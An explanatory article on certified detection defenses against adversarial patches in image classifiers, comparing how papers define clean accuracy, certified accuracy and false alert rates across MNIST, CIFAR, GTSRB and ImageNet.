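# Measuring certified patch detection: clean accuracy, certified accuracy and false alerts

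## How certified patch detection works

An image classifier takes a picture and outputs one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "mud turtle". Most classifiers are neural networks, and an attacker who controls even a small part of the picture can often change the label. A sticker on a road sign may be enough. Researchers call the region the attacker controls an adversarial patch. Certified patch detection is a family of defenses that add a check to an ordinary classifier, called the base model. The defense runs the base model on several copies of the picture, each with a different region hidden, and raises an alert when the labels disagree. For some pictures, defenders can prove that no patch up to a stated size can produce a wrong label without triggering the alert.

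Earlier defenses had no such proofs, and attackers who studied them tended to defeat them. One defense looked for the patch in a map of the pixels that matter most to the classifier, and another smoothed away fine detail; Chiang and colleagues broke both. *ViP* (Li, Zhang and Xie) cites unproven defenses that kept about 70% accuracy on attacked photographs, but only about 50% once the attacker knew how the defense preprocessed the picture. If a proof holds against every possible patch, knowing the defense doesn't help the attacker, at least on the pictures to which the proof applies.

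### The attacker

*Minority Reports Defense* (McCoyd, Park and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first certified detection defense and a threat model that most later work has kept. The attacker can choose one square region anywhere in the image, including on top of the object, and set each pixel inside it to any value, but cannot change pixels outside it. The attacker also has complete knowledge of the base model. *PatchGuard++* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) adds perfect knowledge of the defense, so the guarantee does not depend on secrecy.

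In symbols, let x be the clean image, meaning the image without an adversarial patch. Let p be a grid of the same size with 1 inside the square and 0 elsewhere, and let x″ hold whatever the attacker wants to show. The attacked image is then

x′ = (1 − p) ⊙ x + p ⊙ x″

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel.

The defender does not need to know where the patch is, but must set an upper limit on its size in advance. If the real patch is larger, the guarantee no longer holds. The defender assumes a square patch mostly for convenience, since the same proof covers any smaller or irregular patch that fits inside the square. A long, thin strip of equal area may not fit, in which case it needs its own masks.

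McCoyd and colleagues tested how large a patch an attacker needs to fool a model that reads handwritten digits in 28×28-pixel images. Each attack tried to make the model output a particular wrong digit, one that the model had given a very low probability. A 4×4 patch succeeded on 19% of the images, a 6×6 patch on 45% and an 8×8 patch on 80%. On images where a 6×6 patch could work, it worked from 41 different positions on average, so guarding a few likely positions would be of little use.

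### Test images and patch sizes

Researchers usually state patch size as a share of the image's area, so the number of pixels depends on the image size. Four public labelled image datasets appear repeatedly in this literature.

| Dataset | Contents | Common patch | Share of area |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, 10 classes, 28×28 pixels | 5×5 | 3.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 small photographs, 10 classes, 32×32 pixels | 5×5 | 2.4% |
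| GTSRB | photographs of German road signs, 43 classes, various sizes | 5×5 after rescaling to 32×32 | 2.4% |
| ImageNet | over a million photographs, 1,000 classes, usually cropped to 224×224 pixels | 32×32 | about 2% |

Rescaling an image and its patch together doesn't change the share of the image that the patch covers. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses a 5×5 patch on road signs at 32×32 pixels and a 20×20 patch on the same signs at 128×128, and each patch covers 2.4% of the image. Similarly, a 5×5 patch on a CIFAR-10 image becomes 35×35 when the image is enlarged to 224×224 to suit a modern base model.

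Giving a patch's size as a percentage of the image's area makes it sound smaller than it looks. On an ImageNet photograph 224 pixels wide, a "2%" patch is 32 pixels wide, a seventh of the image's width.

### Masks and the strict agreement rule

A mask hides one region of the image from the base model. McCoyd and colleagues paint the region grey. Other defenses work further inside the network. PatchGuard++ erases the internal features computed from the region. *PatchCensor* (Huang, Ma and Li, 2023) uses a vision transformer, a network that divides the image into blocks and lets them exchange information, and excludes the hidden blocks from that exchange. In every case the base model still outputs a label, called a masked prediction.

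Since the defender does not know where the patch is, the defense needs a covering mask set, in which at least one mask fully covers any patch of the stated size, wherever it lies. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) defines this set formally and gives a simple way to build one. Neighboring masks have to overlap, because a patch lying across the border between two masks that merely touch would not fit inside either. Along one axis, masks m pixels wide, placed every s pixels, cover every patch up to m − s + 1 pixels wide. Saxena and colleagues use masks 9 pixels wide at steps of 5, which cover patches up to 5 pixels wide, and a 6×6 grid of them spans a 32×32 image.

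The defense then runs the base model once on the whole image and once for each mask. Under the strict agreement rule, it raises an alert whenever any masked prediction differs from the prediction on the whole image; Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, state the rule in this form. (Some defenses soften it and count only those masked predictions that the base model makes with enough confidence.)

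Huang and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. Take an image of 30×30 pixels and cut it into nine blocks of 10×10, numbered like the keys of a telephone:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | 8 | 9 |

Each of the four masks hides a square of four blocks: 1-2-4-5, 2-3-5-6, 4-5-7-8 or 5-6-8-9. A 5×5 patch is narrower than a block, so it can touch at most two neighboring columns and two neighboring rows of blocks. The blocks it touches therefore always lie inside one of the four squares, so the masks form a covering mask set.

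Suppose the image shows a stop sign, and the base model outputs "stop" for the whole image and under all four masks. These labels agree, so the defense raises no alert. An attacker then places a patch across the border between blocks 7 and 8, and the base model now outputs "speed limit 50" for the whole image. Two of the masks leave the patch in full view and the mask over 5-6-8-9 hides only part of it, so the attacker may well control those three masked predictions. But the mask over 4-5-7-8 hides the patch completely, so the base model still outputs "stop" under that mask. This one disagreement is enough to trigger an alert.

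Each toy mask hides 400 of the 900 pixels, but masks hide a much smaller share of the picture at realistic sizes. If a 224×224 photograph is divided into blocks of 16×16 pixels, a 32×32 patch can touch at most three blocks in each direction, so by Huang and colleagues' formula each mask hides 48×48 pixels. That is under 5% of the picture, and 144 such masks cover every patch position. Most objects remain recognizable with so little missing, so the labels on a clean image usually agree.

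### The proof

For the guarantee to hold, the base model must output the true label for the clean image under every mask in the covering set. Suppose it does, and an attacker adds any patch of the stated size.

1. Some mask in the set hides the whole patch. This is just the definition of a covering mask set.
2. Under that mask, the attacked image and the clean image are identical, because they differed only where the mask now lies. The base model receives the same input in both cases and outputs the same label, which by the condition is the true one.
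3. If the patch has changed the prediction on the whole image to a wrong label, that label differs from the masked prediction in step 2, and the strict agreement rule raises an alert.

The attacker can only cause an alert or leave the label correct. This holds whatever the patch looks like and however the attacker found it. It holds even if the attacker controls all the other masked predictions, because one disagreement from a prediction the patch doesn't affect is enough to cause an alert. Li and colleagues prove a more general version without masks, which requires only that at least one classifier in a set gives the same output with and without the attack. They use it to cover attackers with two patches.

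Step 2 takes more care when the defense hides internal features instead of pixels. In many networks a single pixel can influence features all over the image, so masking a few features would leave traces of the patch. Xiang and Mittal therefore use a network in which each feature depends on only a small window of the image (33×33 pixels), and they make the mask large enough to remove every feature the patch could affect.

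### Detection and recovery

Certified detection is a proof that, for a given image, any patch of the stated size either leaves the prediction correct or triggers an alert. The defense may output an alert instead of a label, so an attacker who cannot cause an undetected error may still be able to cause an alert on every image. Whether that is tolerable depends on what happens after an alert. Xiang and Mittal are thinking of a car that warns the driver and hands back control. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal object that a fully autonomous car has no driver to take over, and that being unable to make a prediction is then itself a failure.

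Their own defense aims at certified recovery, a stronger proof that the defense still outputs the correct label, without abstaining. It starts with the same masks. If the masked predictions disagree, the defense takes each masked image that gave a minority label and adds every mask in the set to it, one at a time. If the first mask already hid the patch, the label should stay the same because no patch is left to affect it. If the first mask missed the patch, one of the second masks will hide it and the label should change. The defense outputs a minority label that stays the same under every second mask, or the majority label if there is none.

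Recovery sets a much harder condition on the clean image than detection does, since the base model must be right under every pair of masks. With the 36 masks that Saxena and colleagues use, recovery needs 666 correct predictions, while detection needs 36. In their tests on GTSRB road signs, an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, earned the recovery certificate on 4.8% of test images, and retraining it on masked signs raised the figure to 60.0%. In a smaller network, the error rate was about 3% with masks near the border but between 50% and 59% with the four central masks, because a speed limit of 30 looks like one of 80 once the digits are covered. This also affects detection, since a single mask over the digits is enough to break its condition.

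The pairs include each mask paired with itself, which is the same as using it once. Any image with a recovery certificate therefore also has a detection certificate for the same masks, but the reverse does not hold. So a higher percentage for a detection defense does not show that it is the better defense.

### Certifying without an attack

The condition in the proof concerns only the clean image and its true label. To certify an image from a labelled test set, a researcher runs the base model on it under every mask and checks each output against the label, without having to build a patch. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that pass, though the exact definition varies. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal point out that testing particular attacks would add nothing to this figure, since no attack within the stated limits can push the defense below it.

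After deployment, the defense receives images that have no labels and may already carry a patch, so it can only apply the alert rule. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines two separate functions, one that certifies clean images before deployment and one that issues warnings afterwards. The absence of a warning is evidence rather than a certificate, and its strength depends on how many images of that kind passed certification beforehand. MRCert is designed to certify incoming images as well, in the recovery setting and with up to four masks at a time. It does so for 35.1% of ImageNet images against patches 16 pixels wide.

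McCoyd and colleagues suspected that many images that fail certification are safe in practice and merely lack a proof. Later attacks give this view little support on difficult images. In their 2025 experiments, Zhou and colleagues used patches 32 pixels wide to defeat the strict agreement rule on almost all the uncertified ImageNet images and more than a quarter of the uncertified road signs.

Huang and colleagues illustrate such an attack with a photograph of a mud turtle. On the clean image, 69 of the base model's predictions were "mud turtle" and 53 were "terrapin", a similar animal. The attacker only had to change the 69 "mud turtle" predictions, and after the attack all 122 were "terrapin". The defense therefore raised no alert on the attacked photograph, although the label was wrong. It would have raised one on the clean photograph, which the base model labeled correctly.

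## Clean accuracy and false alerts

The defense labels the mud turtle photograph correctly but also raises an alert, even though the photograph has no patch. Some researchers count such images toward accuracy on clean images and others do not, but both call the result "clean accuracy". On ImageNet, the two figures can differ by more than ten percentage points for the same defense.

### Two quantities with one name

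McCoyd and colleagues count a clean image as a success only if their defense labels it correctly and raises no alert. The turtle fails this test. Huang and colleagues ignore alerts and count every clean image that the base model labels correctly, including the turtle. They warn in a footnote that their definition differs from that of earlier work on certified detection, and explain that they want to show how pretraining affects the base model. *Patch Robustness Certification for Transformer via Black-box Testing Approach* (Huang, 2023), a master's thesis on the same defense, repeats the warning in the main text. Zhou and colleagues also ignore alerts.

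Raw clean accuracy, A, ignores alerts, while alert-free clean accuracy, N, leaves out every image with an alert.

A describes only the base model. Huang and colleagues write that their defense, PatchCensor, keeps the clean accuracy of the model it wraps. This is true by definition, and would also be true of a defense that raised an alert on every picture. A also doesn't depend on the size of the patch. In their ImageNet results for an off-the-shelf base model, A stays at 81.8% for all seven patch sizes, from 0.5% to 25% of the image. Over the same range, the share of images with a correct label and no alert falls from 72.0% to 37.1%, because larger masks hide more of the object and cause more disagreements.

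So A does not measure the burden a defense places on its users, but it is still worth reporting. Xiang and colleagues released a public leaderboard of certified patch defenses in March 2022, and Xiang maintains it. It lists base-model accuracies on clean ImageNet photographs of 83.7% for ViP and 63% for the strongest version of PatchGuard++. Without these figures, a reader could not tell how much of ViP's higher N comes from its alert rule and how much from a better model.

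### Four outcomes for a clean image

Each clean image has one of four outcomes, because its label is right or wrong and the defense does or doesn't raise an alert. Zhou and colleagues report the share of images with each outcome for the strict agreement rule on ImageNet. They tested 50,000 photographs against a 2% patch, using 36 masks. Their base model was MAE, a vision transformer pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images.

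| Share of clean images | No alert | Alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 69.3% | 13.2% | 82.5% |
| Wrong label | 6.6% | 10.9% | 17.5% |
| Total | 75.9% | 24.1% | 100% |

Here A is 82.5%, the total of the first row, and N is 69.3%. The difference is the 13.2% of photographs that, like the turtle, the base model classifies correctly but the defense raises an alert on.

The false alert rate, F, is the share of correctly labeled clean images on which the defense raises an alert. Here it is 13.2 / 82.5 = 16.0%.

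The three quantities have a simple relation. Suppose a test set has n clean images, the base model labels a of them correctly, and the defense raises an alert on b of those a. Then

A = a/n

F = b/a

N = (a − b)/n = (a/n) × (1 − b/a) = A(1 − F)

The figures above give 82.5% × (1 − 0.16) = 69.3%. The equation is most useful rearranged as F = 1 − N/A, because a reader can often find A and N for a defense but not F. In this example the false alert rate is 16.0%, while the difference A − N, which is easy to mistake for it, is 13.2 points. For the same difference, a less accurate base model would have a higher false alert rate.

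The equation assumes that the defense outputs the base model's label for the whole image. McCoyd and colleagues' defense takes its label from the masked predictions instead, so the equation is only approximate for it. On Fashion MNIST, a dataset of small clothing pictures, their base model labeled 93.8% of unmasked images correctly, while at one setting the defense labeled 93.9% correctly without an alert. The equation would give a false alert rate slightly below zero. The difference is well within the variation between their training runs, but it could not occur if both figures used the same label.

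The total alert rate is the share of all clean images on which the defense raises an alert, whether the label is right or wrong. In the table it is 24.1%, about 1.5 times F. Silent accuracy is the share of correct labels among the images without an alert, here 69.3 / 75.9 = 91.3%. For someone who uses only those labels, 8.7% will be wrong, about half the base model's error rate of 17.5%.

Huang and colleagues had already obtained almost the same result on ImageNet with a different vision transformer, which they fine-tuned (trained further) on pictures with hidden regions. They also published the rates for three other datasets, including Food-101, a set of photographs of dishes.

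| PatchCensor, fine-tuned, 2% patch | A | N | False alert rate | Total alert rate | Silent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.8% | 92.8% | 6.0% | 6.9% | 99.8% |
| Food-101 | 83.4% | 67.6% | 18.9% | 29.1% | 95.3% |
| GTSRB | 97.1% | 70.3% | 27.6% | 28.8% | 98.8% |
| ImageNet | 82.7% | 69.4% | 16.1% | 24.1% | 91.4% |

The two alert rates are nearly equal on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, where the base model makes few errors, so almost every alert falls on a correct label. On Food-101 and ImageNet, the rates differ by eight to ten points.

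The road-sign results show that A can be high even when false alerts are frequent. The base model reads 97.1% of the signs correctly, yet the defense raises an alert on more than a quarter of those. Without fine-tuning, the base model does slightly better, at 97.4%, but N is only 40.9%, so the defense raises an alert on 58% of the signs that the model reads correctly. Huang and colleagues suggest that alerts are frequent because a sign fills most of its picture, so a mask is more likely to hide something important.

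Silent accuracy can mislead in a different way, because a defense can raise it by issuing alerts more often. When Huang and colleagues prepared their ImageNet defense for patches of 25% instead of 0.5%, silent accuracy rose from 90.0% to 94.6%. But the total alert rate rose from 18.1% to 51.8%, so fewer than half the photographs passed without an alert.

The share of images the whole system gets right depends on what happens after an alert. In Zhou and colleagues' results, it is 69.3% if every alert counts as a failure and 82.5% if users ignore the alerts. If a person checks every image with an alert and always labels it correctly, the share is 93.4%, since the only remaining errors are the 6.6% of images with a wrong label and no alert.

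### Is an alert on a misclassified image false?

None of these photographs contains a patch. McCoyd and colleagues count a false positive whenever their defense treats a benign image as malicious, whether or not the predicted label is correct. By that definition, every alert on a clean image is false, so the figure to report is the total alert rate. Zhou and colleagues call an alert false only if the predicted label is correct. They also count a missing alert on a misclassified image as a fault, and measure this with the false silent ratio, the share of misclassified clean images that raise no alert. This ratio is 37.9% for the strict agreement rule on ImageNet.

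They give the example of a cliff warning sign that the base model misreads as lifting the speed limit. Nobody has attacked the sign, but an alert could still save the car. Huang and colleagues take a similar view when they compare their defense to selective prediction, in which a classifier may decline to answer.

The disagreement is about what an alert means. If it means that someone has put a patch on the object, every alert on a clean image is false, but if it means that the label is unreliable, the alert is false only when the label is right. Which meaning fits depends on who responds. A driver who takes over will read the sign herself, so the alert helps her whenever the car had misread it. A guard who goes to look for a sticker on a clean object will find none, so the trip is wasted whether or not the label was right.

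Clean photographs that raise an alert are more likely to be misclassified. Out of 1,000 clean photographs, the strict agreement rule in the table above raises an alert on 241, of which 132 were classified correctly and 109 incorrectly. It flags 62% of the misclassified photographs and 16% of the correctly classified ones. This is a weak argument for certified detection in particular, because a classifier that declined to answer when its confidence was low would probably catch many of the same errors without masks.

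There is a good case for reporting both F and the total alert rate. F measures how many usable labels the defense loses, and the total alert rate measures how much work the alerts create for whoever handles them. In the ImageNet example, reporting F alone understates that work by a third.

### Comparison tables that mix the two

The two definitions do little harm within a single paper, but they cause problems when authors collect results from several papers into one table. McCoyd and colleagues tested three settings of their defense on CIFAR-10, each with a different confidence threshold. Huang and colleagues include all three in their comparison table with the certified accuracies unchanged, but for clean accuracy they give the accuracy of the base model, which is in the neighboring column of the original table.

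| Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy in McCoyd and colleagues (N) | Clean accuracy in Huang and colleagues (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 77.6% | 78.8% | 92.5% |
| 62.1% | 90.6% | 92.5% |
| 43.8% | 92.4% | 92.5% |

This is consistent with their definition, but it hides the trade-off that McCoyd and colleagues show, in which a stronger guarantee brings more false alerts. Their approximate false alert rate is 15% at the first setting, 2% at the second and 0.1% at the third. In the later table, the first setting has the highest certified accuracy and loses no accuracy on clean images, so there seems to be no reason to use either of the others.

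Huang and colleagues list four ImageNet settings for PatchGuard++, with certified accuracies from 28.0% to 39.0%, and give the same clean accuracy, 62.96%, for all four. Xiang's leaderboard lists a clean accuracy of 62.9% for the setting with the lowest certified accuracy, but 60.9% for the one with the highest.

The leaderboard follows the older definition, so it lists ViP's clean accuracy on ImageNet as 74.6%, where Zhou and colleagues give 83.7%. Both figures are correct, and the leaderboard also lists 83.7% in a separate column for the accuracy of the undefended model. ViP's certified accuracy is also 74.6%, because the two measures count the same images. Under the strict agreement rule, a correctly labeled image raises no alert exactly when every masked prediction is also correct, and that is the condition for the proof.

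A reader who takes one number from each source can easily get the ranking wrong. ViP is ahead of PatchCensor on both measures, but the leaderboard gives 74.6% for ViP and the paper by Huang and colleagues gives 81.8% for PatchCensor. Comparing those two figures makes PatchCensor seem seven points better on clean photographs.

When clean accuracy isn't defined, papers can report it differently for the same defense, as happened with ScaleCert (2021). Huang and colleagues left its clean accuracy blank because they could not find the value that belonged to its best certified accuracy. Zhou and colleagues also mark it as missing, while Xiang lists 58.5% with the defense and 73% for the undefended model.

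With A and N side by side, the false alert rate follows for each defense. These figures are for ImageNet and a 2% patch.

| Defense | A | N | False alert rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViP | 83.7% | 74.6% | 10.9% |
| PatchCensor, fine-tuned | 82.7% | 69.4% | 16.1% |
| Strict agreement rule, tested by Zhou and colleagues | 82.5% | 69.3% | 16.0% |
| ScaleCert | 73.0% | 58.5% | 19.9% |
| PatchGuard++, at 39.0% certified accuracy | 63.0% | 60.9% | 3.3% |

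The low rate for PatchGuard++ comes from a more tolerant alert rule, and its certified accuracy is much lower than ViP's.

A and N give only a range for the total alert rate, because neither includes alerts on misclassified images. The rate is at least A − N, if no misclassified image raises an alert, and at most 1 − N, if they all do. For ViP, the range is 9.1% to 25.4%. One more figure, such as the share of all images without an alert, would determine the exact rate.

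The choice of definition also affects comparisons with certified recovery. A recovery defense never raises an alert, so its clean accuracy is the share of clean images it labels correctly. In the comparison table of Huang and colleagues, the recovery defense PatchGuard has a clean accuracy of 43.6% on ImageNet. According to the leaderboard, this is the accuracy with the defense in place, and the undefended model scores 44.4%. PatchCensor's figure in the same column is the accuracy of its undefended model. The column therefore reflects the accuracy that recovery defenses lose, but not the alerts that detection defenses raise on clean images.

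For PatchGuard the difference is less than a point, but it matters because Huang and colleagues object to recovery partly on the grounds that it lowers accuracy on clean images. By Xiang's figures, the best PatchCleanser entry on the leaderboard loses only 0.9 points on ImageNet, from 84.8% to 83.9%. PatchCensor loses more than 13 points if alerts count as losses. An alert is less harmful than a wrong label from a failed recovery defense, which comes without warning. Still, it is hard to maintain that only recovery lowers clean accuracy.

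### Errors in the PatchCensor tables

Zhou and colleagues make a more serious complaint about PatchCensor. They say in a footnote that the two main tables in the journal version give results in different metrics under the same names, but they don't specify which metrics. They add that Huang and colleagues corrected this in an updated preprint, from which Zhou and colleagues take their PatchCensor figures.

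The preprint supports this for clean accuracy, since it gives A for every detection defense that has a figure. Huang's thesis contains the same numbers, including the 92.5% repeated three times. Both documents have other inconsistencies between their main tables and the detailed results later on.

For ImageNet, the main table pairs the off-the-shelf model's clean accuracy of 81.8% with the fine-tuned model's certified accuracy of 69.4%. The off-the-shelf model's certified accuracy is 67.2%, and the fine-tuned model's clean accuracy is 82.7%. Certified accuracy equals N under the strict agreement rule, so calculating the false alert rate from the main table gives 15.2%. The true rates are both higher, at 17.8% without fine-tuning and 16.1% with it.

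On CIFAR-10 the mixing hurts PatchCensor. The main table gives it a certified accuracy of 84.1%, just ahead of the 83.3% for an adapted version of Minority Reports that Huang and colleagues built for comparison. Judging by the detailed results, PatchCensor's figure comes from a model without fine-tuning and its rival's from a model with it. When both have fine-tuning, PatchCensor reaches 88.3% and leads by five points. (The matching rows are for a 4.6% patch and the main table is for 2.4%, but at the enlarged image size PatchCensor needs the same masks for both.)

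The largest discrepancy is in the road sign results. For a 2% patch and a fine-tuned model, PatchCensor has a clean accuracy of 99.89% and a certified accuracy of 83.71% in the main table, but 97.09% and 70.33% in the detailed results. Zhou and colleagues noticed this and used the lower pair. However, they kept the main table's figures for the adapted Minority Reports, 96.4% and 54.7%, although the detailed results for that defense are also lower, at 92.5% and 48.4%. As a result, PatchCensor's lead in certified accuracy is about 16 points in their table, compared with about 22 in the detailed results.

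PatchCensor outperforms the adapted Minority Reports in all these versions, but its implied false alert rate on road signs varies from 16.2% in the main table to 27.6% in the detailed results.

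## Certified accuracy at a given patch size

Researchers usually rank detection defenses by certified accuracy, which is the share of test images that the base model labels correctly and for which a proof covers every patch up to a stated size. Published definitions agree on this but differ on whether the clean image may trigger an alert. For a detector that alerts on every image, that choice changes the score from zero to the highest possible.

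### What each definition requires

Minority Reports (McCoyd et al.) counts an image toward certified accuracy if it meets two conditions. The defense must label the clean image correctly without an alert, and any attack on the image must either leave the label unchanged or trigger an alert. The paper calls an image that meets the second condition but has the wrong label "certified safe" and leaves it out of certified accuracy.

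Huang and colleagues call an image verified if every masked prediction agrees with the prediction on the whole image. The certified accuracy of their defense, PatchCensor, is the share of images that are both verified and correctly labeled. Li and colleagues use nearly the same definition for ViP, except that ViP outputs the label the masked predictions agree on. In both defenses, an image that fails the agreement check gets no certificate in testing and raises an alert in use.

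HiCert, the defense that Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2025, has one function for certificates and another for alerts. HiCert certifies an image if every patched version that gets a wrong label would trigger an alert, even if the clean image triggers one too. Zhou and colleagues chose this definition because it requires as few assumptions as possible about clean images.

They also object to how PatchCensor and ViP define a successful attack. Those defenses are guaranteed to detect a change from the label the model gave the clean image, which doesn't help if that label was already wrong. For example, if the model mislabels a cliff warning and the defense raises an alert, an attacker could add a patch that keeps the wrong label and removes the alert. The objection is sound, but it doesn't affect certified accuracy, which counts only images the model labeled correctly, so any change to the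 label makes it wrong.

Zhou and colleagues report a certified ratio, which is the share of all test images, including misclassified ones, that have a certificate. Including misclassified images adds almost nothing under the strict agreement rule. Their base model misclassified 8,751 ImageNet photographs, and every masked prediction was correct for only one of them.

### A detector that always alerts

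A detector that raises an alert on every image would stop an attacker from getting any wrong label past it. It would also be useless, even if its base model had 82.5% raw clean accuracy, because it would flag every clean image too.

A detector that alerts on every image scores 0% under McCoyd and colleagues' definition, because no clean image passes without an alert. It also scores 0% under the PatchCensor and ViP definitions, which count any image with an alert as unverified. Under HiCert's definition it scores 82.5%, because every harmful patched image triggers an alert and so every correctly labeled image is certified.

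| Defense | Condition on the clean image | May a certified image raise an alert when clean? | Score of the always-alert detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority Reports | correct label, no alert | no | 0% |
| PatchCensor | correct label, all masked predictions agree with it | no | 0% |
| ViP | all masked predictions agree on the correct label | no | 0% |
| HiCert | correct label | yes | 82.5% |

Zhou and colleagues note that HiCert certifies every image and warns on every input when its confidence threshold is set to 1.

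In the first three rows, certified accuracy cannot exceed alert-free clean accuracy, because every image that counts toward C also counts toward N. A certified accuracy of 70% therefore means that at least 70% of clean images get a correct label and no alert. Under HiCert's definition, certified accuracy is limited only by raw clean accuracy, and extra alerts can raise it but not lower it, so it does not measure how often users will see an alert.

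That doesn't make the definition wrong. Zhou and colleagues point to nuclear plants and earthquake warnings, where operators accept interruptions and false alarms for the sake of safety, and it is reasonable to measure protection and inconvenience separately. But certified accuracy in this sense means little without the false alert rate next to it. (They do report both.)

### Reading the false alert rate from certified accuracy

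Under the strict agreement rule, the definitions give the same number, which also determines the false alert rate. Suppose the base model correctly labels a clean image whose true label is y.

1. The defense raises no alert exactly when every masked prediction equals the prediction on the whole image.
2. The prediction on the whole image is y, so this happens exactly when every masked prediction is y.
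3. This is the condition for the proof of certified detection, so the image earns a certificate exactly when it raises no alert.

The images that count toward certified accuracy are therefore the same ones that count toward alert-free clean accuracy:

C = N

Since N = A(1 − F), it follows that

F = 1 − C/A

For the strict agreement rule on ImageNet, with C = 69.3% and A = 82.5%, the equation gives 1 − 0.84 = 16.0%. This matches the rate Zhou and colleagues measured by counting alerts.

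Many papers report only raw clean accuracy and certified accuracy, which is enough for a defense with this rule. Zhou and colleagues tested such a defense with three base models and three datasets, including CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The patch covers 2.4% of the image for CIFAR-100 and 2% for the others. The last column below follows from the other two.

| Dataset | Base model | A | C | F = 1 − C/A |
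|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | MAE | 82.5% | 69.3% | 16.0% |
| ImageNet | ordinary vision transformer | 81.7% | 64.9% | 20.6% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 80.4% | 55.9% | 30.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | MAE | 90.2% | 75.0% | 16.9% |
| GTSRB | MAE | 97.5% | 74.3% | 23.8% |

On ImageNet, the three base models are within about two percentage points of each other in raw clean accuracy, but the false alert rate with ResNet-50 is nearly twice the rate with MAE. The difference comes from how well they classify images with a hidden region. MAE's pretraining on images with hidden parts probably explains much of its advantage.

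The equation also means that this rule has no trade-off between protection and false alerts. If certified accuracy rises while raw clean accuracy stays the same, the false alert rate must fall.

The equation can be badly wrong for any other alert rule. PatchGuard++ has a more tolerant rule, and its figures of 39.0% and 63.0% would give a false alert rate of 38%, but the actual rate is 3.3%. For the always-alert detector under HiCert's definition, C equals A, so the equation gives 0%, but the actual rate is 100%. In Minority Reports, groups of masked predictions may abstain. An abstention prevents a certificate without causing an alert, so certified accuracy can be far below alert-free clean accuracy. At one CIFAR-10 setting, certified accuracy is 62.1% and alert-free clean accuracy is 90.6%.

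### Attackers can still force alerts

Every definition counts an attacked image as a success if the defense raises an alert, so an attacker could trigger an alert on every image even if certified accuracy were 100%. This is easy under the strict agreement rule, because one masked prediction that disagrees is enough. To cause an undetected error, the attacker has to make all the predictions agree on the same wrong label.

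In the experiments for MRCert, Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 random ImageNet photographs with one patch each and then ran the undefended base model on them. The model labeled 14.6% correctly with patches 16 pixels wide and none with patches 32 pixels wide. If the strict agreement rule had protected this model, the larger patches would have triggered an alert on every certified photograph, and no photograph would have had both a correct label and no alert.

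Certified accuracy is the share of images on which an attacker can at worst cause an alert. The harm from a forced alert depends on the setting. Zhou and colleagues describe a face recognition checkpoint where someone wearing an adversarial sticker should not pass as another person without a warning. A forced alert there only brings the wearer closer scrutiny. On a public road, one sticker on a sign could raise an alert in every car that passes.

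### Images of unknown origin

What does the guarantee still cover when an incoming image, which may already carry a patch, raises no alert?

Huang and colleagues answer that it is only statistical, because the defense relies on the masked prediction that hides the patch being correct. The attacker cannot influence that prediction, but the base model can still get it wrong. This is how the attacked mud turtle passed as a terrapin without an alert.

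The guarantee applies to a population of images. With probability θ, the prediction on an image from that population is correct and no attacker can change it without triggering an alert. Certified accuracy on clean test images estimates θ, and mistakes in the predictions that the attacker can't control can affect at most a share 1 − C of images. All this assumes that the images in use resemble the test images.

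If a single attacked image raises no alert under the strict agreement rule, either the base model gives its clean original the same label, or the original would have raised an alert. This follows because the two images differ only inside the patch, so they are identical under the mask that hides it and receive the same label. The turtle is an example of the second case. Someone who has only the attacked photograph can't tell which case applies.

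Huang and colleagues suggest using θ to indicate how far to trust a label once the image has passed the check. This works poorly when attacks are common. In the worst case, the attacker gets a wrong label past the strict agreement rule on every ImageNet photograph without a certificate (30.7%) and triggers an alert on the rest (69.3%). Zhou and colleagues' results for clean photographs then give the following shares.

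| Share of incoming images attacked | Correct labels among images with no alert |
|---|---|
| 0% | 91.3% |
| 1% | 90.9% |
| 10% | 87.4% |
| 50% | 65.0% |
| 100% | 0% |

θ is 69.3% in every row. It limits how many of all incoming images can end in an undetected error, but it isn't the probability that a label without an alert is correct. That probability also depends on how often someone attacks, which a test set of clean images cannot reveal.

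Zhou and colleagues later addressed this problem with MRCert. They write that detection with masks gives no guarantee after deployment, and they use certified recovery instead, relying on an argument that Yatsura and colleagues made in 2023. Suppose a defense can prove that no single further patch would change its output for an incoming image. One such patch could restore the original pixels, so the output for the incoming image must equal the output for the clean original.

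Earlier recovery defenses with masks cannot give this proof for an image whose label a patch has changed. Their certificate requires every masked prediction to match the prediction on the whole image, and the mask that hides the patch breaks the match. MRCert first works out whether the image seems to contain a patch:

1. It applies every pair of masks. If all the predictions match the one on the whole image, it outputs that label. It certifies the label if the match also holds under every three masks.
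2. Otherwise, it looks for one mask after which any two further masks leave the prediction unchanged. It treats the image as patched and outputs the label under that first mask. It certifies this label if the prediction also survives any three further masks.

If neither step finds a label, MRCert makes a best effort on the assumption that there are two patches, but gives no certificate.

In Zhou and colleagues' terms, a clean image passes round-trip certification if it keeps its label under every combination of four masks. MRCert is then guaranteed to recover and certify the label of every version of that image with one patch. On ImageNet, 38.7% of photographs pass with the correct label for patches 16 pixels wide, and 15.6% for patches 32 pixels wide. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the figures are 87.4% and 66.7%.

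Zhou and colleagues also tested MRCert on photographs they had attacked. Of the ImageNet photographs on which the patch fooled the base model, MRCert correctly labeled and certified 35.1% at 16 pixels and 24.8% at 32 pixels. PatchCURE, an earlier recovery defense that uses masks, certified none of them. At 16 pixels, PatchCURE correctly labeled 67.6% of all the patched photographs, compared with 62.4% for MRCert, but it gave no way to tell which labels to trust.

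Even this certificate proves only that the label is the one MRCert would give the clean original, assuming the image has at most one patch of the stated size. The label can still be wrong, because MRCert can certify a mistake that the base model makes on clean photographs, such as labelling a turtle as a terrapin.

### Larger patches

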